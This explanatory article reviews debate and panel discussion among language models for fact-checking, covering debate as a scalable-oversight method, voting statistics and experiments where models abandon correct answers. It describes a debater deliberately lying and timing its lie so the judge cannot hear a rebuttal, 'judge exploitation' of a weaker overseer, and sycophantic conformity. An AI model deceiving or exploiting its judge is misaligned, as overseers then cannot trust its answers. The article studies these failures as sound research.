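# How fact-checking by debate or discussion among language models goes wrong

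## How do language models check a claim together?

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to decide whether a claim is true. A system takes a claim and some evidence, such as passages from news reports or official documents, and returns a verdict of supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. The software is now often a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from very large amounts of it. These models make mistakes, which read as fluently as their correct statements. Researchers have therefore tried using several models to answer the same question, hoping that one will catch what another has missed.

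Language models check a claim together in two main ways, both called debate. In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it, and a separate judge decides. In a panel discussion, several models answer on their own, read one another's answers, revise, and then vote. Many papers call this "multi-agent debate", although no model has to defend a side and there is no judge. In both methods, each participant speaks or revises once per round.

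### Judged debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to judge directly. In their game, two copies of a system see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner, and each debater tries only to win. The two may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. The game is mainly a training method, and once training is over, the system can answer without a debate.

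The proposal depends on one premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a system that learns to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent can expose a lie. To see why it might hold, suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below about a million. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of those figures must be wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice then divides that half in two and gives a figure for each part. After twenty splits a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

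Irving and colleagues generalise this. Let H be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question q and the statements made about it. If Alice opens the debate, she can force a win when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) is true, meaning that she has an opening such that, for every reply, she has a further answer, and so on, until the check comes out in her favour. With perfect players, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single proposed answer unaided can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and say that whether the premise holds for human judges and ordinary questions is an empirical matter. Another early paper, *Scalable agent alignment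 via reward modeling* (2018), raises the question of whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

Their own experiment used images instead of language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two players took turns revealing pixels, one for the true digit and one for a false digit named in advance, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. In fact-checking, the closest equivalent to a pixel is a quotation, and several later experiments include a tool that marks quotations as verbatim.

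Those experiments also differ from the original game in what the debaters and the judge know. Irving and colleagues needed debaters who were better than the judge but had none, so they suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with people, using debaters who had read a story and a judge who had not. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did the same with language models as the debaters. Both teams assigned the sides, so one debater always had to argue for a wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, withhold no information from the judge and assign no sides. One model proposes a solution, and a critic is free to agree with it.

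Testing whether the second debater adds anything requires a version without one. Michael and colleagues introduced such a version, called consultancy. A single adviser argues for an answer chosen at random to be right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions. The researchers meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. But an adviser who is wrong half the time by design is a weak baseline for debate, since a real assistant may be right more often. Elasky and colleagues use a milder "open" consultancy, in which the adviser defends an answer it produced itself.

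### Panel discussion

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed the other procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each model first answers the question alone. It then receives the other models' answers with a short instruction, which in one version reads "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". This second step repeats for a set number of rounds. The instruction does not mention checking anything against a source.

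Their usual panel was three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023, debating for two rounds. Compared with a single model, the panel raised the share of correct facts in short biographies of computer scientists from 66.0 to 73.8 percent, and accuracy on a set of exam questions from 63.9 to 71.1 percent. They didn't run a majority vote on those two tasks, so it is unclear how much a plain vote would have improved the results. They also noticed that panels sometimes settled confidently on a wrong answer.

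Later versions usually end in a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the procedure as follows. Each model i of N gives a first answer yᵢ,₀. In each later round t, it produces a new answer yᵢ,ₜ from the question and the answers of round t − 1. After T rounds, a voting rule V selects the verdict from the final answers y₁,T … y_N,T, normally the most frequent one. If T is zero, the result is an independent vote, in which no model sees another's answer. The natural comparison for a panel is an independent vote among the same number of models, or of repeated samples from one model.

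An independent vote uses less computation than a discussion, so comparing the two cannot show whether models improve by seeing each other's answers or only by reconsidering their own. *Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a condition in which the same models go over the same question for the same number of rounds, but each sees only its own previous answer.

The members of a panel may be copies of one model (a same-model panel) or different models (a mixed panel). Copies tend to miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than agreement among different models.

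### Two different jobs

Judged debate is meant for oversight. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe the aim as having one superhuman system point out the flaws in another's output, so that people can still supervise work they could not assess alone. The judge is weaker than the debaters, and the debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right answer. A panel has the more everyday purpose of producing a better answer than one model would give.

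Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish panel discussion from debate before a judge, as do Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. In a panel, the models that hear the arguments also vote, so a persuasive mistake can turn a correct vote into a wrong one. Debaters with assigned sides do not change their answers, so only the judge can be misled. The models' knowledge and ability can also differ between the setups. If a judge who cannot see a text does better when debaters quote from it, that is weak evidence about a panel whose members can all read the text. Likewise, a weak judge may gain a lot from hearing two strong models debate even if three copies of a small model gain nothing from discussion. Findings about how a model responds to another model's argument might carry over, since judges and panel members both read such arguments.

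Some designs combine debate and discussion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had several judges read the same debate and, in some conditions, discuss it before deciding. A result from such a design may concern the debate or the judges' discussion, so it helps to check which.

### One claim through both procedures

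Take an invented claim: "Lead in Norhaven's tap water has halved since 2020." There are three passages of evidence.

- **Passage A**, from the water company's annual report: the average reading was 8 micrograms per litre in 2020 and 4 in 2024.
- **Passage B**, from the company's sampling notes: since 2022, staff have let the tap run for two minutes before filling the bottle, which washes out lead that has collected in the pipes.
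- **Passage C**, from a university survey: in 2024 researchers sampled the same homes without running the tap first, as the company did in 2020, and measured an average of 7.

The correct verdict is "refuted" because the level fell from 8 to 7 on a comparable basis. A reader with only passage A would answer "supported", and one with A and C but not B would probably answer "conflicting evidence".

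Suppose a panel of three models checks this claim. At first, each model sees only the claim and the passages. Two might answer "supported" and cite the annual report, while the third answers "refuted" and explains the change in sampling. An independent vote would end at this point with the wrong verdict, "supported", by two votes to one.

In round 1 each model receives all of that again, plus its own answer and the other two. The first two models now have a reason they had overlooked. If they recheck passage B, they switch, and the discussion has corrected their error. The third model can see that it is outnumbered, and it may switch to "supported" even though neither of the others has mentioned sampling. In round 2 the models read only the latest answers. If the dissenter has by then shortened its point to "a university survey found a smaller drop", the discussion no longer includes the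 two-minute rule. Here every model can still look it up, but in some experiments each model holds only part of the evidence. Once nobody repeats a fact, the models that don't hold it can no longer see it.

In the debate, one debater must argue "supported" and the other "refuted". Both have the passages, but the judge has only the claim and the two proposed verdicts. In round 1 the debaters write at the same time, without seeing each other's text. The first quotes the fall from 8 to 4 and the second quotes the survey's 7, so the judge sees two numbers that conflict. In round 2, after each has read the other's opening, the second quotes the two-minute rule, and the first falsely asserts that the survey covered different homes. In round 3 the second refutes this lie by quoting the words "the same homes". This illustrates the premise of Irving and colleagues, and it depends on the judge being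 able to trust the quotation.

The wrong side could still win. The second debater might never quote passage B. The first might save its lie for round 3, when the second can no longer reply. Or it might point out that many laboratories run the tap before sampling. That may well be true, which leaves the second debater nothing to refute, but it is irrelevant to whether lead halved. The judge is in an even worse position in consultancy, where an adviser assigned to "supported" quotes the annual report and the judge would have to think to ask how the company took its samples.

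### What researchers measure

Final accuracy is the share of claims for which the procedure's final verdict is right. It leaves out a lot, as a hypothetical example with ten claims shows.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| After discussion | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong |

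Six of the ten verdicts are correct both times, but four verdicts changed. Claims 2 and 7 went from right to wrong (harmful changes), and claims 3 and 8 went from wrong to right (corrective changes).

Papers often give these as rates. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) define a vulnerability rate, P(wrong now | correct in the previous round), and a recovery rate, P(correct now | wrong in the previous round). In the table, the first is 2 out of 6, or 33 percent, and the second is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent. Someone comparing only the percentages would conclude that discussion had helped, but two answers were lost and two gained, so the number of correct answers did not change. Bertalanič and Fortuna come close to making this mistake. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on hard exam questions, they report 12.9 percent vulnerability and 18.9 percent recovery and call the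 exchange net-constructive. If about six in ten answers were correct beforehand, which is near the accuracy they report, those rates mean roughly 7.7 correct answers lost and 7.6 gained per hundred questions.

The agreement rate is the share of panel members who give the most common answer. It doesn't measure whether that answer is correct, so Batra and colleagues separately count the panels that unanimously give a wrong answer.

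Evidence retention is the share of the participants' initial facts that still appears in what they write after a given round. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measure it by breaking the evidence into atomic facts, short statements that can each be verified separately. The Norhaven passages contain about six. If the panel's last answers mention three of them, retention is one half. The exact formula divides the number of facts present both before and after by the number present at either time, and it is applied to the panel as a whole and to each member. A model that keeps its own two facts and picks up two more from a colleague therefore scores 0.5, even though it has lost none. The score for the whole panel is a safer measure of loss.

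The main measure for judged debate is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer. Khan and colleagues compute it from debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side has a more capable debater. For consultancy, they average the judge's accuracy across cases where the adviser argues for the right answer and cases where the adviser argues for the wrong one. With two options, random guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

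These procedures mostly go wrong in four ways. A model may give up a correct verdict after reading the others' responses, sometimes out of conformity, meaning that it switches because the others disagree, whatever their reasons. A panel may reach premature consensus, agreeing before its members have examined the evidence or their disagreement. Facts may drop out from round to round, so that the verdict rests on less information than the participants had at the start. Finally, a debater can win by judge exploitation, which means winning the judge's approval through the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

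## Does discussion beat the same number of independent answers?

If the three models on a panel each answer a question alone and then revise twice, they produce nine answers, whereas a single model asked once produces one. Du and colleagues found that panels beat single models. This could be because the models read one another's answers or because there were more answers to combine, which can help even without discussion. A fair test therefore compares the discussion with a vote among nine independent answers.

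A discussion takes more computation than the same number of independent answers, because the models have to read one another's text. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round discussion among three models with nine independent answers. The discussion took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Other researchers equalise the amount of text written or the estimated running time instead, which can change the result.

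### What a vote gains without any discussion

Suppose five voters choose between "supported" and "refuted". Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or which four voters are right. So the majority is right about 84 percent of the time, although no single voter is right more than 70 percent of the time. Nine such voters would reach 90 percent. Voting lowers accuracy when voters are usually wrong. If each of five voters is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

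The gain depends on independence, and it shrinks quickly without it.

| Five voters, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All independent | 83.7% |
| One voter copies another | 78.4% |
| Two voters copy the same third voter | 70.0% |
| All five give one shared answer on half of the claims and vote independently on the rest | 76.8% |
| All five always give the same answer | 70.0% |

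If one of five voters copies another, the panel is exactly as accurate as three independent voters, because only four independent opinions remain and one of them counts twice. If two voters copy the same one, that voter controls three of the five votes and decides every claim alone.

Errors can also coincide without any copying. A model that is right on 70 percent of claims may simply get the same 70 claims right every time. Five samples from it will then agree on the other 30 as well, and the vote adds nothing. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for the general case. If each of K voters is wrong with probability ε, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

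ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the voters are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance keeps falling as the panel grows. At ρ = 0.5, five voters have about the same variance as 1.7 independent ones, and a panel of any size has more variance than two independent voters.

Laddha and colleagues' own results suggest that real correlations can be very high. They asked 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to mark other models' solutions as correct or incorrect. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55 percent of the time. They then tried every panel of three from the five best judges, and the best panel's vote was right 89.61 percent of the time. Three independent judges of that quality would have reached about 97 percent, so these judges must have made largely the same mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors by the software that supplied the reference verdicts,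 since it can misread unusual number formats.

Similar overlap appears in larger collections of models, according to two studies summarised in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). Kim and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with one third by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for pairs in which both models were accurate. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Shared mistakes can change the result of a vote among more than two options, because two correct votes out of five can win if the three wrong votes are split but lose if all three agree.

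When most models make the same mistake, a vote among their independent answers cannot correct it, but a discussion might if one model has a good argument.

### Why hearing other answers need not help

Choi and colleagues argue mathematically that discussion alone does not make the models more accurate. They treat each model's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. A model with seven white balls for the correct answer and three black balls for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.7. In every round, each model receives the panel's latest answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

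Formally, model i has a vector αᵢ,ₜ with one positive number per answer. It draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities) with parameters αᵢ,ₜ, and then draws its answer from those probabilities. On average it gives answer k with probability αᵢ,ₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ / Σⱼ αᵢ,ₜ⁽ʲ⁾. If cᵢ,ₜ counts the answers it has just heard, the update is

αᵢ,ₜ = αᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + cᵢ,ₜ

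In one example, five copies of a model each start with seven white balls and three black, which represents a 70 percent belief in the correct answer. If four of the first five answers are correct, every copy ends the round with 11 white balls out of 15, and its belief rises to 73 percent. If only two are correct, it ends with 9 out of 15, and its belief falls to 60 percent. On average 3.5 of the five answers are correct, so the expected belief after the round is (7 + 3.5) / 15, which is still 70 percent.

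A sequence with this property is called a martingale: given everything that has happened so far, the expected next value equals the current one. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves this way. If pᵢ,ₜ is model i's belief in the correct answer, then

E[pᵢ,ₜ | αₜ₋₁] = pᵢ,ₜ₋₁

Discussion still moves some panels to the right answer and others to the wrong one, but in expectation these shifts cancel out.

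The theorem is about each model's belief, and discussion can still make the final vote less accurate. After one round, all five urns in the example contain the same balls, so chance variation in the first answers affects every model in the same way. Averaged over the possible first rounds, the final vote is right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 83.7 percent for a vote before the discussion. If the models start with weaker beliefs, worth one ball in total instead of ten, the final vote's accuracy drops to 78.0 percent.

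The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that each model's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the models whose answers it sees. This is true of identical copies that all see each other's answers. It is false for a weak model among stronger ones, and the weak model would improve on average. Choi and colleagues define a panel-wide measure that remains a martingale even in mixed panels, so the weak model's improvement need not improve the panel as a whole.

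The other assumption seems more vulnerable. In the urn, a wrong answer adds exactly as many balls as a correct one, and the reasons behind it make no difference. If models found sound arguments more convincing than unsound ones, their accuracy would tend to rise. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out how good this checking has to be. They add an extra weight Wₖ to each answer k, representing the support it gains when a model checks the arguments. The probability of the correct answer goes up only if

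W_correct / Σₖ Wₖ > the current probability of the correct answer

In the example, the correct answer starts at 70 percent, so checking helps only if it places more than 70 percent of its weight on that answer. Checking that placed 60 percent there would do harm, even though it favours the correct answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to reasons. They took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier discussions, removed every mention of the answer, matched the arguments for length and showed them to two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. On both sets of exam questions, both models favoured the correct answer more after reading the correct argument. Its log-odds were higher by 2.0 to 5.5, which means its odds were at least seven times higher. The urn therefore leaves out the effect of reasons, at least for these two models. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B,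 showed no gain from discussion across rounds, much as the urn predicts.

Confidence scores can also break the symmetry. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that accuracy tends to rise if models' stated confidence correlates with being correct. More varied first answers raise the starting odds of a correct result but leave the later rounds as neutral as before. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites both the martingale result and a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), who prove that discussion can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. The mathematics alone does not settle whether discussion beats independent answers, because that depends on how well real models tell good arguments from bad ones.

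### Discussion against votes in experiments

Choi and colleagues compared discussion with a plain vote among five copies of a model, using seven sets of questions that covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and people's preferences between chatbot replies. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1 percent, the best form of discussion 73.8 percent and the vote 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. The vote used only the five first answers, a third of the fifteen produced by a two-round discussion in which each copy reads all the others' answers.

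The Qwen result, however, depends on one task, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent and the best-scoring discussion format 76. Without arithmetic, the Qwen averages are 73.2 percent for the vote and 73.4 for the discussion, while for Llama the vote still leads by about two points. The arithmetic result also fits the theory poorly. The panel's first vote was almost always right, so a neutral process should not have lowered its score to 67 percent after three rounds, well below the 81 percent of a single model.

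In the same paper, the researchers tested how much discussion could achieve by using the answer key to lock in a model's answer once it was correct. Five-round discussions with Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 83 percent, six points above the vote. Real systems have no answer key, so the researchers also tried two substitutes. In one, a model keeps its answer if it matches the previous majority. In the other, it adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30 percent. Both beat ordinary discussion but averaged about 76 percent at best, still below the plain vote.

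Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers exactly, tested many more models, and found discussion no better than a vote. They used 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion total parameters. Three copies of a model discussing over three rounds scored 91.2 percent on school mathematics, against 91.0 for a vote among nine independent answers. On exam questions the scores were 76.5 and 76.8. On common-sense questions the vote scored higher, at 80.6 to 78.3, the only clear difference among the four tasks with automatic scoring. Discussion did beat a single model by three to seven points on these three tasks, and corrective changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones.

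Mixing models did not help either. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 panels of three different models and compared each panel's discussion with a vote among nine answers from the same three models. The discussions scored 1.04 points lower on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61).

They also found a technical fault that may affect other studies. Long discussions sometimes exceeded a model's input limit, and the software cut them off without warning. Before the correction, discussion scored 1.8 points below the vote, and afterwards the two were level. They chose small models because frontier models already get nearly everything right on these benchmarks. The results are therefore weak evidence about what frontier models would gain from discussing questions they find hard.

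*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports results slightly more favorable to discussion. It tested nine models on 500 questions from each of 13 datasets. The table gives average percent accuracy on the seven text datasets. The discussion uses three copies of a model and lasts two rounds. In the last column, one model has to argue against the other.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Discussion | Opposing roles |
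|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
| InternLM3 8B | 59.9 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65.1 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.8 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Discussion beat the vote for four of the five models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points on average, but it used at least six answers while the vote used five. Results also varied widely between tests. With discussion, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.6 points above the vote on one set of exam questions and 5.2 points below it on graduate-level science. Li and colleagues conclude that discussion helps more with reasoning than with knowledge, but they compare it with a single answer. Compared with the vote, discussion helped Qwen2.5 14B about equally on mathematics (1.4 points) and general knowledge (1.2 points).

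On questions about images, discussion beat the vote by a wider margin, about two to five points on most models. But the vote, which combined step-by-step answers, was a weak baseline on these questions. For four of the five models, it scored below a single direct answer.

Li and colleagues also sorted 100 failed cases by hand. In 65, the models had reinforced one another's mistakes. In 17, a correct answer came up during the discussion but the final selection missed it. In the remaining 18, a correct model switched to the others' wrong answer, or the exchange degenerated into repetition or broken formatting. Discussion may not have caused all 65 of the first group, because if all three models start out wrong, they will appear to reinforce each other, and an independent vote would have failed too. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how often discussion corrected a wrong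 answer. The 17 missed answers are perhaps more useful to know about, because a better selection method could have picked them.

In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, discussion was always less accurate than the panel's best single member working alone. Three judges gave their verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. Copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.0 percent, against 87.8 for a single copy. The best mixed panel reached 84.5 percent, 3.3 points below its strongest member. The researchers suspect that a one-word verdict gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake spreads easily. Fact-checking verdicts are just as short, so the same problem could arise there. But these judges could see the reference answer, and much of their job was to compare it with the solution, whereas a fact-checker has to weigh evidence. The figures also compare each panel with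 its best single member, not with a vote among the same three models.

### Where discussion comes out ahead

In several recent studies with matched budgets, discussion beat independent answers, usually by one to three points. Zhao and colleagues found the largest of these gains. They compared a vote over 20 answers with a discussion in which four copies of the model generated 20 answers in total. Averaged over eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and other subjects, Qwen3-4B scored 74.8 percent with discussion and 71.6 with the vote. OLMo-3-7B scored 60.1 and 58.2.

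Most of Qwen's 3.2-point gain comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where discussion got 30 right and the vote got 18. That set accounts for 2.5 points of the gain, and discussion leads by an average of only 0.8 points on the other seven. OLMo's gain is spread over more sets, but these also have only 60 questions each, so a ten-point difference is six questions. Zhao and colleagues later repeated the discussions with five random seeds but didn't repeat the vote, so it's hard to say how much of the lead would remain if both were repeated.

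Their account of where gains must come from is still useful. They call a question recoverable if at least one first answer is correct but the majority is wrong. Discussion gains when it corrects the majority on one of these questions or finds a correct answer that nobody had at the start, and it loses when it turns a correct majority wrong. A panel that starts out mostly right has many more correct answers to lose than recoverable ones to gain. Suppose the majority vote is right on 70 questions out of 100 and 12 more are recoverable. If discussion corrects half of the 12, it gains six. If it also turns one in ten of the 70 wrong, it loses seven and ends up one behind the vote.

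Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, matched the methods on estimated running time instead. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult exam questions. The best vote scored 68.7 percent, and the best discussion, with four copies of the model and two rounds, scored 70.0. Each figure is uncertain by about three points. A related method, in which several layers of models each combine the previous layer's drafts into new ones, scored 71.4 percent. Using a better model made a much larger difference. A single answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 64.3 percent, while no arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter version reached 53.

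*MADIAVE* (2025) tested GPT-4o on inferring product attributes that the listing does not state outright. Two copies discussing over five rounds scored 87.9 percent, compared with 86.7 for a vote among ten answers, which takes the same number of calls, and 85.7 for a single answer. Other arrangements scored lower. Over two rounds, three copies scored 86.8 percent, four scored 85.2 and five scored 86.2, so the discussions with four and five copies did worse than the vote.

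Far larger improvements appear in logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested panels of three models on puzzles in which each character always lies, always tells the truth or may do either. With four characters, the panels solved 17 percent of the puzzles before discussion and 69 percent after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3 to 36 percent. There was no control with the same budget, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from discussion. The models took the characters one at a time, arguing about each and then reconsidering, and a single model led through the puzzle in the same way might also have improved a great deal. Discussion could still plausibly help with puzzles, because a model can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements far more easily than it can find one.

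Results were less consistent on reading questions that require several steps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, capped every method at 960 generated tokens per question. In the discussions, two copies of a model exchanged arguments before a moderator gave the verdict. With Llama 3.1 8B, discussion scored 43.7 percent and a vote among three answers scored 40.3. With Ministral 3 8B, the vote won by 49.0 to 47.0. The cap favoured discussion on these questions, because the votes left many more of the allowed tokens unused. On school mathematics, discussion cut Llama's score from 83.3 percent to 60.7, while for Ministral it beat the vote but lost to a single answer. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, Tran and Kiela (2026) limited reasoning tokens on similar reading questions and found that none of five multi-model designs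 clearly beat a single call, unless the text supplied with the question was badly corrupted.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi then sorted the reading questions by how far the three votes had agreed. When all three of Llama's votes matched, accuracy was almost the same with and without discussion, at 51 and 52 percent. When all three differed, discussion raised accuracy from 16 to 35 percent. Ministral's accuracy rose less, from 19 to 25 percent. These groups contain only 74 and 93 questions, and no answer has a majority when all three votes differ, so almost any further effort might have helped. The improvement may not have required discussion, since Bertalanič and Fortuna found that small models revising alone did at least as well as small models in discussion.

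## Why do models give up correct answers?

In the Norhaven example, the outnumbered model might have given up its correct verdict out of conformity. But it might have changed its answer anyway when asked to reconsider, been persuaded by another model's plausible but wrong argument, or been confused by the extra text. Researchers can't distinguish these causes by counting changed answers, so they have run versions of the panel that remove one cause at a time.

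### Panels that lose accuracy

Wynn and colleagues built ten panels of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. Each panel discussed 100 questions from each of three tests for two rounds, and the researchers repeated this with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the majority vote was right before and after discussion.

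| Panel | Common sense | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
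| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on common sense. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors of about one to four points. On average, panels lost 3.4 points each on common sense and exam questions and gained 0.3 on mathematics. All seven losses of more than five points came from panels that included Mistral, the weakest of the three models. Some of these losses may have occurred because the software failed to read some answers, rather than because the models changed them. Three copies of Mistral ended at 24.4 percent on four-option exam questions, where guessing would give 25.

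The models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the others shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the people they talk to, so they told the models that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff and that their goal was to maximise it. This did not noticeably reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

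The experiment had no condition in which the models revised their answers without seeing one another's responses, so it is unclear how many of these correct answers they would have given up anyway.

### Discussion compared with revising alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared discussion with isolated self-correction. They used ten copies of one model at a time, and each copy answered once and then revised twice. In the discussion, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, shortened reasoning and stated confidence. In isolated self-correction, each copy received its own previous answer and an instruction to revise, but nothing from the other copies. In a third condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether a longer prompt alone is enough to disrupt its answers. All three conditions ended with a vote.

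The first three columns of figures give the accuracy of that vote in percent. The last three describe only the discussion.

| Test and model | Discussion | Unrelated text | Alone | Correct answers lost (%) | Answers matching the most common peer answer (%) | Produced but not chosen (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 73.4 | 5.7 |
| Hard mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
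| Hard mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 9.3 |
| Hard exam questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 85.5 | 13.7 |
| Hard exam questions, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 80.5 | 19.0 |
| Hard exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 70.2 | 24.3 |

Revising alone beat discussion in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. This is good evidence that discussion did not help these models. The paper's most striking figures, in the last three columns, are weaker evidence of conformity than they appear.

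"Correct answers lost" is the vulnerability rate. The 70.0 percent rate comes from one model on one test, and the other rates range from 6.9 to 21.4 percent. Models also lose correct answers when they revise alone. For Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, the rate was 6.2 percent alone and 6.9 percent in discussion.

Bertalanič and Fortuna define the next measure as how often a model abandons its own reasoning for the most common answer among its peers, but their appendices describe it as the share of all models whose answer matches that one, including models that gave it from the start. On the exam questions, an average of 87.2 percent of the Qwen copies agreed with one another before any discussion, so a match of 85.5 percent afterwards doesn't show that many switched to the most common answer. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, 95.4 percent matched on mathematics, yet no copy gave up a correct answer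 in the last round.

The final column compares how often at least one of the ten copies gave the right answer with how often the vote chose it. For Ministral on mathematics, these figures were 53.0 and 20.7 percent, a gap of 32.3 points. But a gap can also come from scattered guesses. If ten models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94 percent of the time, yet their vote would usually be wrong. On the exam questions, the gap was larger when the models revised alone (41.7 points for Llama) than when they discussed their answers (24.3 points).

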